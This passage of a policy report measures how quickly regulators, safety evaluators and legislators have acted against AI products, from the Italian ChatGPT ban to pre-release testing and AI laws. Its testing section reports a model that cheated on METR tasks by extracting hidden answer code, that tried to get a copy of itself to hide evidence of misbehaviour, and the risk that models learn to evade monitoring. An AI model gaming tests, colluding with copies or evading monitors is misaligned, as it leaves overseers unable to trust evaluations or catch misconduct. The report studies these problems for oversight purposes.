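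### Acting before the investigation ends

The Garante relied on Article 58 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. This article lets a national authority temporarily or permanently limit or ban a company's use of personal data. The authority can impose a temporary limit while it is investigating.

An Italian rule saved further time by letting the Garante's president act alone when a case is too urgent to wait for a meeting of the four-member panel that normally decides. The president's measure loses all effect unless the panel ratifies it at its next suitable meeting, which must take place within 30 days. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023), an earlier order against another chatbot, sets out this rule. The panel ratified the ChatGPT order after nine days.

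The order also took effect as soon as OpenAI received it, and OpenAI had 20 days after that to defend itself.

The Garante issued its emergency order ten days after the leak, but it took 593 days to fine OpenAI after investigating the same conduct. It imposed the €15 million fine on 2 November 2024. OpenAI took about 45 days to answer each of two sets of questions. After receiving the first answers, the Garante took 140 days to send its second set, and it took almost seven months after the final hearing to reach a decision.

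A court in Rome annulled the fine on 18 March 2026 without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law. According to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026), the court objected that the wrong authority had made the decision. Under the GDPR, a company with a European base answers mainly to the authority of the country where that base is. OpenAI had no such base when ChatGPT launched, so any national authority could act against it. In February 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its European base, and the court held that the Garante should then have handed the case to the Irish regulator.

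The ruling shows that Italy would have less freedom to repeat its 2023 emergency order, though it did not cancel that order, which had ended long before. The GDPR still lets any national authority take provisional measures in exceptional circumstances, but for three months at most, so a measure would expire before the end of a four-month window.

### Replika and DeepSeek

The Garante had used the same emergency procedure eight weeks before the ChatGPT order, against Replika, a chatbot made by the American company Luka that acts as a friend or romantic partner. Journalists had tested the app and found that it gave children unsuitable replies. The Garante confirmed that Replika asked new users only for a name, an email address and their gender, and that it did not block people who said they were underage. On 2 February 2023 its president ordered Luka to stop processing the data of people in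 Italy.

Luka promptly blocked access, according to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025). The company asked the Garante to lift the order in March and again in April, but the Garante did not conditionally suspend it until 22 June, 140 days after issuing it. OpenAI had obtained the same kind of suspension in 12 days. Both companies had offered new privacy notices and age checks, so the difference may have had more to do with how many people were waiting for ChatGPT. The Garante fined Luka €5 million in April 2025.

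In January 2025 the Garante moved even faster against the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose chatbot had just become popular worldwide. It sent DeepSeek questions on 28 January. DeepSeek replied the next day that it did not operate in Italy, that European privacy law did not apply to it, and that it had removed its app from Italian app stores. On 30 January the Garante's panel rejected this argument and banned DeepSeek from processing the data of people in Italy. According to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), the app was gone from the stores, but people with existing accounts could still use the website.

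DeepSeek's refusal to engage probably shortened the case, because the Garante had nothing to negotiate. It also left no obvious way to end the ban, which was still in force in March 2026.

South Korea's privacy regulator got a different result from DeepSeek by making a recommendation. The company agreed to suspend new downloads from 15 February 2025, according to Apostol's *DeepSeek Apps Suspended in South Korea*. The regulator had been watching the service since its January launch in the country, according to ThaiCERT's *South Korea Temporarily Suspends DeepSeek App Downloads Over Data Protection Concerns* (2025). It then carried out a rapid inspection and found that DeepSeek had sent users' data and prompts abroad without permission. The app returned to the stores on 28 April. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* reports that DeepSeek had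 accepted only some of the regulator's recommendations.

### The blocks on Grok

In January 2026 three Southeast Asian governments blocked Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI offers through the social network X. People were using it to turn photographs of real women and children into sexual images. Indonesia blocked it on 10 January and Malaysia on 11 January (Ng and Tarigan, 2026, *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds*). The Philippines announced a ban on 15 January.

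Before blocking Grok, Malaysia's regulator sent the companies formal notices on 3 and 8 January demanding effective safeguards (TechNode Global, 2026). X replied on 7 and 9 January. The regulator found the replies inadequate because X relied mainly on users to report bad images after Grok had made them (TechNave, *MCMC temporarily restricts access to Grok in Malaysia*, 2026). It imposed the block two days after the second reply and lifted it on 23 January, when X confirmed that it had added safeguards (The Vibes, *MCMC lifts Grok access restrictions on X platform*, 2026).

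Trajano (2026), in *Grok*, argues that the three governments acted quickly because they had blocked websites for years over pornography, gambling and illegal sales, and so already had the legal powers and technical arrangements. Trajano doubts that religious conservatism explains the blocks, since other conservative countries faced the same images but acted less forcefully.

### How long the orders took

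The table measures each delay from the earliest event with a known date, which for all three Grok blocks is Malaysia's first notice. The misuse began before that notice, so the true delays were somewhat longer.

| Service and country | First dated sign | Block began | Days from sign to block | Block ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika, Italy | Press reports, undated | Early February 2023 | Unknown | Conditional suspension on 22 June 2023, 140 days after the order |
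| ChatGPT, Italy | 20 March 2023, data leak | 31 March 2023 | 11 | 28 April 2023, after 28 days |
| DeepSeek, Italy | 28 January 2025, regulator's questions | 30 January 2025, website still open | 2 | Still in force in March 2026 |
| DeepSeek, South Korea | January 2025, launch | 15 February 2025, new downloads only | 15 to 45 | 28 April 2025, after 72 days |
| Grok, Indonesia | 3 January 2026 | 10 January 2026 | 7 | By 1 February 2026, after about three weeks |
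| Grok, Malaysia | 3 January 2026 | 11 January 2026 | 8 | 23 January 2026, after 12 days |
| Grok, Philippines | 3 January 2026 | 15 January 2026 | 12 | By 26 January 2026, after at most 11 days |

It is unclear when Indonesia lifted its block on Grok. ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026) reported on 26 January that access was back, but The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026) appeared on 1 February.

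Even a delay of 45 days, the longest possible figure for South Korea, would leave 75 days of a four-month window.

### Ordinary investigations of the same conduct

Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation of X over the Grok images on 12 January, the day after Malaysia's block. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, but it needs a court order to block a service. It also normally has to issue a provisional decision and consider the company's reply before it finds the company at fault. The European Commission opened its own formal investigation on 26 January, three days after Malaysia had lifted its block.

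An investigation can change a company's behaviour before the regulator reaches a decision. By 15 January X had told Ofcom that it had taken steps to stop Grok's account on X from making intimate images of people. Ofcom (2026) welcomed this but kept the investigation open. Several governments were pressing X that week, so it is impossible to say how much the British inquiry contributed.

The European inquiries into ChatGPT are a better guide to how long ordinary investigations take, because they have had years to finish. In spring 2023 authorities in Spain, Poland, France and several German states opened investigations, and a European task force started to coordinate them. A year later the task force published only preliminary views. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) found that by March 2026 the Italian fine was still the only final decision about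 ChatGPT's launch period, and the court in Rome had just annulled it. Canadian regulators published their finding that ChatGPT had collected personal data without valid consent in May 2026, three and a half years after the launch.

The same pattern appeared after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach on 21 July 2026 and Anthropic reported its own incidents on 30 July. By mid-October the European Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models, The Next Web reported, citing Euronews. On 4 December, according to Reuters, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. That was 136 days after OpenAI's disclosure, longer than a four-month window, and the Commission had not yet opened a formal investigation.

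The Commission started slowly partly because its powers to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models began only on 2 August. OpenAI had also shut down the models involved, which made the matter less urgent. But the Commission also faces a legal difficulty that could recur in a real emergency. Some lawyers argue that the act's research exemption covers tests inside a company, and an acceleration of AI research would take place largely inside companies. If the lawyers are right, the Commission could restrict the sale of a model in Europe but might be unable to control how its developer uses it in research.

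### The steps that take months

A regulator can issue an emergency order faster than a fine partly because it has to establish less. The Garante could act against ChatGPT on the evidence of a missing privacy notice. To justify the fine, it had to establish how OpenAI had trained its models and on what legal basis. OpenAI held most of that information, and each set of questions added weeks.

Letting a company reply takes about as long before an order as after it, but it delays the order only if the regulator has to wait for the reply. Malaysia's regulator gave X a few days to answer each notice. The Garante sent OpenAI formal charges in January 2024, received its written defence in March and held a hearing in April before imposing the fine. When it issued its emergency order against ChatGPT in 2023, it heard the company a week afterwards.

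How fast regulators can act also depends on how many people must agree. One official could stop ChatGPT in Italy, subject to later ratification. In a cross-border case under the GDPR, the lead authority must show a draft decision to its counterparts in other countries, which can object. Eleven of them objected in an Irish case about WhatsApp, which then went to a European board for a binding decision.

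These steps protect companies from mistakes, and a regulator that skips one can lose its penalty. Italy's Garante lost its only large fine against OpenAI because it kept a case that belonged to Ireland.

### Ways around a national block

Governments can block a service by having its operator refuse connections from addresses in the country, as OpenAI did in Italy, or by having local internet providers cut off access. A virtual private network (VPN) defeats both methods by sending a user's traffic through a computer abroad, so that the user appears to be there.

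The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied Italy's 2023 ChatGPT ban in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), using the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Output in Italy fell by about half in the first two working days after the ban and then recovered, while use of tools for evading internet blocks rose significantly. The recovery suggests that determined users lost access for only a few days.

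South Korea's measure was weaker from the start because it applied only to new downloads of DeepSeek's app. People who already had the app could keep using it (The Express Tribune, *South Korea halts new downloads of DeepSeek over privacy concerns*, 2025), and anyone could use the website.

DeepSeek had also published its model's weights, so people could run copies on their own computers. This hardly mattered to the regulators, because they were worried about personal data going to China, and a copy run locally sends none there. If the danger had come from the model's capabilities, the copies would have made the ban almost useless.

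### What blocks leave running

A national block, like the rollback of a public model, doesn't stop the developer from training new models. The current model also keeps running in other countries, as ChatGPT did outside Italy.

Privacy regulators have acted more directly on AI training in two other cases, both in Ireland. In June 2024, after talks with the Irish authority, Meta agreed to pause its plan to train language models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. The pause lasted nearly a year. In August 2024 the authority made an urgent application to the Irish High Court to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train Grok. X agreed to stop permanently, and the case ended in September. Cross-Border Data Forum notes that no lead authority had used this power against AI training before.

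These cases show that a European regulator can influence training in another country within weeks. But Meta and X lost only one source of data and could still train models on everything else. Losing the posts would matter even less to a company whose models generate much of their own training data.

Regulators can also use blocks as leverage. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's notices and settings to regain the Italian market, and X added safeguards to regain the Malaysian one. Both changes were minor compared with losing a country's users. Halting a frontier training run would be a far larger concession, and Italy has less than 1% of the world's population, so a developer would probably give up the Italian market instead. DeepSeek withdrew its app from Italy's app stores within a day of receiving questions about privacy.

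A group of countries would have more bargaining power than one country alone, which is why Trajano wants Southeast Asian states to agree on common standards. Trajano also warns that separate bans could push harmful content to places with weaker rules. The European Union already has common rules and about 450 million people, but its record with ChatGPT suggests that coordinating can take up the time that emergency powers save.

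### Why these orders could be fast

In all these cases, officials used existing powers against a consumer service that its developer ran on its own servers. Regulators also had years of experience with the offences involved, which were missing privacy notices, indecent images and children's access to sexual material, and they could check for each in an afternoon. If AI research accelerated, they would have no public service to test and no obvious offence to look for.

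Mistaken orders were also easy to reverse. If the Garante had been wrong about ChatGPT, OpenAI would have lost a few weeks of business in one country and could have restored access by removing a filter. Officials could therefore act on incomplete evidence. A mistaken halt to a large training run could cost a developer hundreds of millions of dollars, so officials and courts would want stronger evidence first, and collecting such evidence made the ordinary investigations slow. Lawmakers could avoid some of that delay by making a failure that is simpler to prove, such as not reporting a large training run, an offence in itself. Once a regulator knows that the run exists, it can confirm a missing report as quickly as a missing privacy notice.

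## Safety testing before release: days, weeks or months

Before officials halt a model or a training run, they will want evidence that it is dangerous, and much of that evidence has to come from testing. Testing is part of the assessment stage, so every week it takes leaves less time to act. Outside evaluators have usually had between a few days and four weeks with a new model before its release. A study of whether AI helps people do dangerous work in a real laboratory can take most of a year.

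### The steps of a test

The developer and the evaluator first agree on which version of the model the evaluator will use, what other information it will get and what it may publish. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model of summer 2026, it received the finished model, a version without guardrails, and the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

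The evaluators then connect the model to the software that lets it use tools, and replace test tasks that have become too easy.

Next, evaluators try to draw out the model's full ability, a step called elicitation. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a set of commitments that developers can sign, defines this as technical work to enhance a model so that tests can measure the full range of what it can probably do. Evaluators may rewrite the prompts, add tools, allow more attempts or train the model further. If they stop too early, they will underestimate what the model can do.

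Evaluators also need something to compare a model's score with, usually how well people do the same tasks. They can collect human results in advance and reuse them for each new model. But to measure how much a model helps people, they have to recruit people to use it.

Finally, staff read the records of what the model did, repeat doubtful runs and write up the results. This review can change the answer completely. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's software tasks more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended on how it treated such attempts:

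| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

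OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report before publication. METR changed none of its conclusions as a result, but acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on confidential information.

### How much time evaluators get

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models. The newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). GPT-4, released in 2023, was tested for six months. TechBriefly (2025) reports that testers found GPT-4's worrying capabilities only after two months. One person testing the new model, o3, called the shorter schedule "reckless".

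OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that some testers had worked on checkpoints instead of the final models. A former employee called this bad practice, but OpenAI said the two were nearly identical.

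METR also said that it had tested o3 in a relatively short time and with only simple supporting software, and that more effort to draw out the model's abilities would probably have produced higher scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. TechCrunch later clarified that METR did not mean it had less time than for o1, OpenAI's previous major reasoning model. The evidence that testing time has declined therefore comes mostly from the comparison with GPT-4. METR got access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025, so testing time has not fallen steadily since GPT-4.

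Other developers have also set short schedules. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5. For Sonnet 4.5, the UK AI Security Institute and the safety lab Apollo Research had less than that. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes access more than a few weeks before launch as rare.

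The EU code treats at least 20 business days, or four weeks, as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with three weeks or less can find obvious weaknesses but usually can't design new tests, build software suited to the model or repeat tests that failed. A longer period delays the release, and the developer may keep changing the model in the meantime, so that the version it releases differs from the one the evaluators tested.

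### The US arrangement of 2026

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), told US agencies to design a voluntary system for testing models before release. Under the order, a developer can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The director of the NSA decides which models are covered. The order expressly creates no mandatory licence.

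An earlier draft of the order allowed up to 90 days for the review, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump cancelled the signing of that draft on 21 May because he worried that it could weaken America's lead in AI, The Next Web reports.

The order would be of limited use against runaway AI progress even if every developer took part. Officials use a classified benchmark of hacking ability to decide which models are covered, so a model that was excellent at AI research but unremarkable at hacking could be left out. The 30 days are also counted back from the model's release to outsiders, so they don't limit internal deployment.

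Agencies had until 1 August to design the system, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). GPT-5.6 was ready before then, but the government asked OpenAI to delay the general release anyway, and OpenAI agreed. Perez attributes the government's influence to voluntary testing agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024 with the body that became CAISI. Microsoft, Google and xAI had joined them by May 2026.

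On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies that the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Officials were examining its advanced hacking abilities. Politis' *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay* reports that the Commerce Department approved a wider release after further government tests. The public got the model on 9 July.

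The staggered release lasted 13 days, but the whole review took longer because OpenAI had shown officials what the model could do before 26 June. Under the order's full schedule, the government could have had the model for 30 days before those 20 companies did. With the 13-day staggered release, the public release would then have come 43 days after the government first got access, which is more than a third of a four-month window.

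OpenAI complied but objected to making such reviews the normal practice, arguing in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that they keep the best tools from users and from people who defend computer systems. Its own tests suggested that GPT-5.6 was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks. If so, the delay harmed security in one way, because defenders outside the preview spent 13 more days without the model. The delay also gave OpenAI and its outside testers more time to look for ways around the safeguards while few people had access.

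### A slow test: AI help in a biology laboratory

Some dangers depend on what people can do with a model's help, which testing the model alone cannot measure. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work similar to the steps of making a virus.

Researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group, of 76 people, could use the internet but no AI models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. Participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions between 26 June and 22 August 2025. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group had produced them.

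The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a kind used in gene therapy. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five without AI (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

AI may still have helped. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others. The AI group also tended to get further through most of the procedures. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely on a typical task (95% range 0.74 to 2.62).

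So few people finished that the trial was too small to settle whether AI helped. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. At the internet group's actual completion rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A larger trial would have been more informative, but recruiting and supervising more people could have made it even slower.

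During the trial, participants in the AI group got access to GPT-5 on 7 August and to Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, but most sessions had already taken place with older models.

Hong and colleagues published the trial's results on 18 February 2026, 180 days after the last session and 237 days after the first. Planning, ethical approval and recruitment took more time before the sessions began. Decision-makers may not have had to wait for publication, because the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that helped fund the trial, had a representative on the trial's advisory board.

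Even the eight weeks in the laboratory would take nearly half of a four-month window. Faster computers would not have shortened the laboratory work much, because cells take days to grow and beginners need time to make mistakes. The table shows how much of the window would remain after a test that began on its first day.

| Test | Duration | Days left of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week | At least 113 |
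| GPT-5.6, staggered release | 13 days | 107 |
| GPT-5, METR's access | Four weeks | 92 |
| GPT-4, OpenAI | Six months | None |
| Biology trial, first session to publication | 237 days | None |

An eighteen-month window would have room for any of these tests, though a 237-day trial would take up more than two-fifths of it.

### New models arrive before the results

Developers may replace a model before a slow test of it is finished. If a developer released a new model every two weeks, an evaluator who spent four weeks on each would still be testing one when the next came out. Some of the work carries over between related models, but the evaluator has to check whether the new one behaves differently.

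In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal law under which CAISI would have to evaluate frontier models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. Anthropic's rival proposal would let the government block models that fail. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, argues that the strength of OpenAI's version depends on whether CAISI has enough staff and tools to keep up with every release.

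If CAISI could test two models at a time and needed four weeks for each, it could finish 26 evaluations a year. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers in the United States. If each released a model every two weeks, they would release 130 a year, and 80% would reach the deadline untested.

A deadline protects developers from an agency that delays a harmless model for months because it is short of staff. But it also rewards developers for releasing several models at once or answering questions slowly. Excluding the time evaluators spend waiting for access or information would remove the incentive to answer slowly. CAISI would still have to prioritize among models, and its staff might not know which were most dangerous until they had tested them.

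### Testing after internal use has begun

A company may already be using a model internally when outside evaluators start testing it. OpenAI found troubling behaviour by GPT-5.6 Sol while monitoring internal deployments, and shared those incidents with METR for its evaluation. In one kind of incident, the model had tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught this. But it warned that a later model might seem to behave better only because it had learned to evade monitoring, and that evaluators cannot rule this out without deep access to a company's internal systems.

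Evaluators have begun to get such access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a four-week assessment of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In March 2026, one METR employee also spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the system that monitors its internal agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercise at Anthropic as the first assessment in which outsiders worked inside a frontier developer with employee-like access.

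They recommend making such assessments continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. That would save the weeks otherwise spent arranging access and learning how a company's systems work. A quarterly report could still appear three months after a discovery, when most of a four-month window would be gone, so they also want evaluators to take serious concerns directly to a senior executive or the company's board. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using new models in research would leave time for a short test, but not for the four weeks the EU code recommends.

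### What faster tests leave out

Developers can save time by automating tests. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing on A100-class chips to search for universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of request. The search would take one chip about 80 years, but 10,000 chips could finish it in about three days. Automated testing can cover far more variations than human testers can, and OpenAI continues it after release.

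The company also predicts how a model will behave by having it rewrite the last reply in past ChatGPT conversations. Another program then checks the new replies for unsafe content. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a median error of about 1.2-fold when the method was used to simulate the previous model. The test is quick and useful for ordinary conversation, but it reveals little about how a model would act during weeks of unsupervised AI research, because the sample contains only ChatGPT conversations.

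Automated scoring also becomes less reliable as tasks get longer and models cheat more. On METR tasks that take people over eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that the software had scored as successes, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026). Evaluators can use AI to speed up the review, but METR and Redwood Research found that the AI agents they used to investigate the Hugging Face breach were often unreliable.

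Fast tests can also exaggerate a danger. Leading models had outperformed experts on biology benchmarks before Hong and colleagues' trial, yet beginners who used them in the trial were no more likely to finish the core tasks than beginners who didn't. An official who relied on the benchmarks alone might have restricted the models to prevent a benefit to attackers that the trial could not confirm. Waiting for the trial would have taken eight months and given an inconclusive answer about models that developers had since replaced.

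If the warning window is short, a fast test could justify a provisional halt while slower tests continue. This works best where evaluators already agree on what to measure. They have established tests for hacking, but Khan notes that nobody has an accepted way to measure how far AI has begun to improve itself. Evaluators would have to develop one before the window opened or use part of the window to do so.

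## Legislation: years for AI laws, days for some emergency laws

Tests can show that a model is dangerous, but officials need legal authority to stop it, and no US federal law clearly gives them authority over a training run. Congress could pass one, but the main laws on frontier AI have taken one to five years to go from first draft to binding duties. After some disasters, though, Congress has passed major laws in less than three weeks.

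### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021 but could not enforce the act's rules on general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, until 2 August 2026. The table is based mainly on the Council of the EU's *Timeline*.

| Stage | Dates | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Member states agree on their position | 21 April 2021 to 6 December 2022 | 19.5 |
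| The European Parliament finishes its own | To 14 June 2023 | 6 |
| The two sides negotiate | To 9 December 2023 | 6 |
| Final drafting, votes and publication | To 1 August 2024 | 8 |
| Companies prepare for the general-purpose duties | To 2 August 2025 | 12 |
| Duties apply, but the Commission can't yet enforce them | To 2 August 2026 | 12 |

The whole process took 1,929 days, about three months longer than the five-year window. Politicians reached agreement on day 962, halfway through.

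Legal editing and formal approval took another eight months after the agreement. Parliament voted for the act in March 2024 by 523 to 46, member states approved it in May, and it appeared in the EU's official journal in July, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act*. The next two years gave companies time to comply and the Commission time to hire staff and organise the code of practice for developers.

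The act's strictest duties still do not apply. They cover high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants or works inside medical devices, and they depend on detailed technical standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for these standards in May 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard appeared only in October 2026. The EU has therefore postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and, for AI built into other products, to August 2028, more than seven years after the act was proposed.

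Even the postponement took 250 days. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025 and it took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. That was six days before the first of the high-risk duties would have begun. The amendment also bans AI practices that generate sexual images of people without their consent, starting on 2 December 2026. Malaysia had blocked Grok over such images within days in January, eleven months before the EU's ban was due to start, although the EU already had a suitable bill in progress.

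### How ChatGPT changed the act midway

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, when the Commission's proposal was 19 months old. The Japan Times (2023) noted that the word "chatbot" appeared once in the proposal's 108 pages. The Commission had sorted AI systems by purpose, with heavier duties for riskier uses. A chatbot that can write essays, computer code or medical advice does not fit that scheme well.

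MLex's *EU will struggle to keep AI rules up to date* pointed out in March 2023 that member states had been debating general-purpose AI before ChatGPT existed, and the text they agreed six days after its release already had provisions on such AI. ChatGPT turned this side issue into one of the most controversial parts of the EU's AI Act. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, describe legislators as surprised by ChatGPT's popularity and call Parliament's text of June 2023 the first draft to take full account of such systems.

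France, Germany and Italy tried late in the negotiations to replace binding rules for these models with codes of conduct. According to Agence Europe, negotiators settled the matter in the first 22 hours of the final talks, mostly on Parliament's terms.

Legislators already had a bill open and took just over a year to agree on rules for a technology that had surprised them. That is fast enough for an eighteen-month window. But the rules became binding 32 months after ChatGPT's release and enforceable after 44 months. By then, OpenAI had long since replaced the model that prompted them.

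### California and New York

American states have moved faster, with much narrower laws. California's first attempt, SB 1047, was more ambitious than its second. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut the models down, and the state could have sued them over catastrophic harm. The legislature passed it in August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, arguing that a model's size and cost were a poor guide to its danger.

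Exactly a year later Newsom signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53. Large developers must now publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and report serious incidents, and they may not punish employees who warn of such risks. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, less than a year after Wiener introduced it but almost 23 months after he introduced SB 1047.

SB 53 could take effect quickly partly because the leading developers had already written similar safety plans. Khan, discussing similar duties in OpenAI's proposed federal law, says transparency is the part a government could set up fastest, because companies and regulators already have templates. Officials may learn of problems earlier under SB 53, but the law gives them no power to halt a model.

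New York's legislators introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025 and passed it in June. Governor Kathy Hochul then spent six months negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53, and signed it in December. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, about 22 months after its introduction.

### Federal bills in December 2026

Congress has passed no comparable law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the broadest bipartisan bill in June 2026. It would require large developers to publish safety frameworks and would override state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal want the Energy Department to test advanced models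 for risks that include loss of control. Another bipartisan bill would require a "kill switch" in powerful models.

In mid-September, after AI companies warned publicly about the dangers of their own models, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found that none of these bills had enough support to advance. Speaker Mike Johnson said companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium would give China the lead. President Trump called the issue a "hoax" and said the government already had tremendous power over the companies. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) predicted that Congress would pass nothing before the elections except, possibly, a weak measure on electricity costs.

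That month Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the only one of these bills aimed directly at runaway progress. The magazine Reason wrote in November that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. Casar has since said that a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI), is a priority for the next Congress.

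The November elections gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Three days after the vote, Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) reported their plans. Senator John Hickenlooper wrote that the Senate was acting too slowly and asked the party's next leader to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in a letter published on 19 November (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) reported that Senator Van Hollen, who is running for that post, promised mandatory independent evaluations of leading AI companies and a joint committee on AI.

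The elections changed Congress's agenda more than its ability to pass laws. Every pending bill expires when the new Congress meets on 3 January, so sponsors must start again. By Hickenlooper's count, Democrats could hold as many as 56 of the 100 Senate seats. They would still need four Republican senators to end debate on most bills. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of the House and, if every senator voted, at least eleven Republican senators. If a four-month window had opened on 5 December, the new Congress would have 91 days before it closed on 4 April.

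### Laws that Congress passed in a crisis

Congress has sometimes acted much faster:

| Law | Triggering event | Signed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARES Act | National emergency over COVID-19, 13 March 2020 | 27 March 2020 | 14 |
| Emergency Economic Stabilization Act | Bankruptcy of Lehman Brothers, 15 September 2008 | 3 October 2008 | 18 |
| USA PATRIOT Act | Attacks of 11 September 2001 | 26 October 2001 | 45 |
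| Sarbanes–Oxley Act | Bankruptcy of Enron, 2 December 2001 | 30 July 2002 | 240 |
| Dodd–Frank Act | Bankruptcy of Lehman Brothers, 15 September 2008 | 21 July 2010 | 674 |

The CARES Act provided about $2.2 trillion for households, businesses and hospitals. The 2008 act gave the Treasury up to $700 billion to rescue banks. The PATRIOT Act widened the government's surveillance powers. The two slower laws set new rules, Sarbanes–Oxley for company accounts and auditors, and Dodd–Frank for much of the financial industry.

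These figures make Congress look faster than it was, because the count starts only when nobody could ignore the problem any longer. The bank law passed 201 days after the March 2008 rescue of the investment bank Bear Stearns, which came six months before Lehman collapsed. The CARES Act came 67 days after the first confirmed US case of COVID-19. In the terms used for AI, the short figures measure the decision stage and leave out most of the detection and assessment before it.

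### What made the fast laws fast

In each of the three fastest cases, officials could build on earlier work. The Justice Department had wanted some of the PATRIOT Act's surveillance powers for years, and it sent Congress a draft little more than a week after the attacks. In April 2008, Treasury staff wrote a contingency plan called "Break the Glass" for a banking collapse. The plan included buying banks' mortgage assets, and the staff had a proposal ready for Congress within five days of Lehman's bankruptcy.
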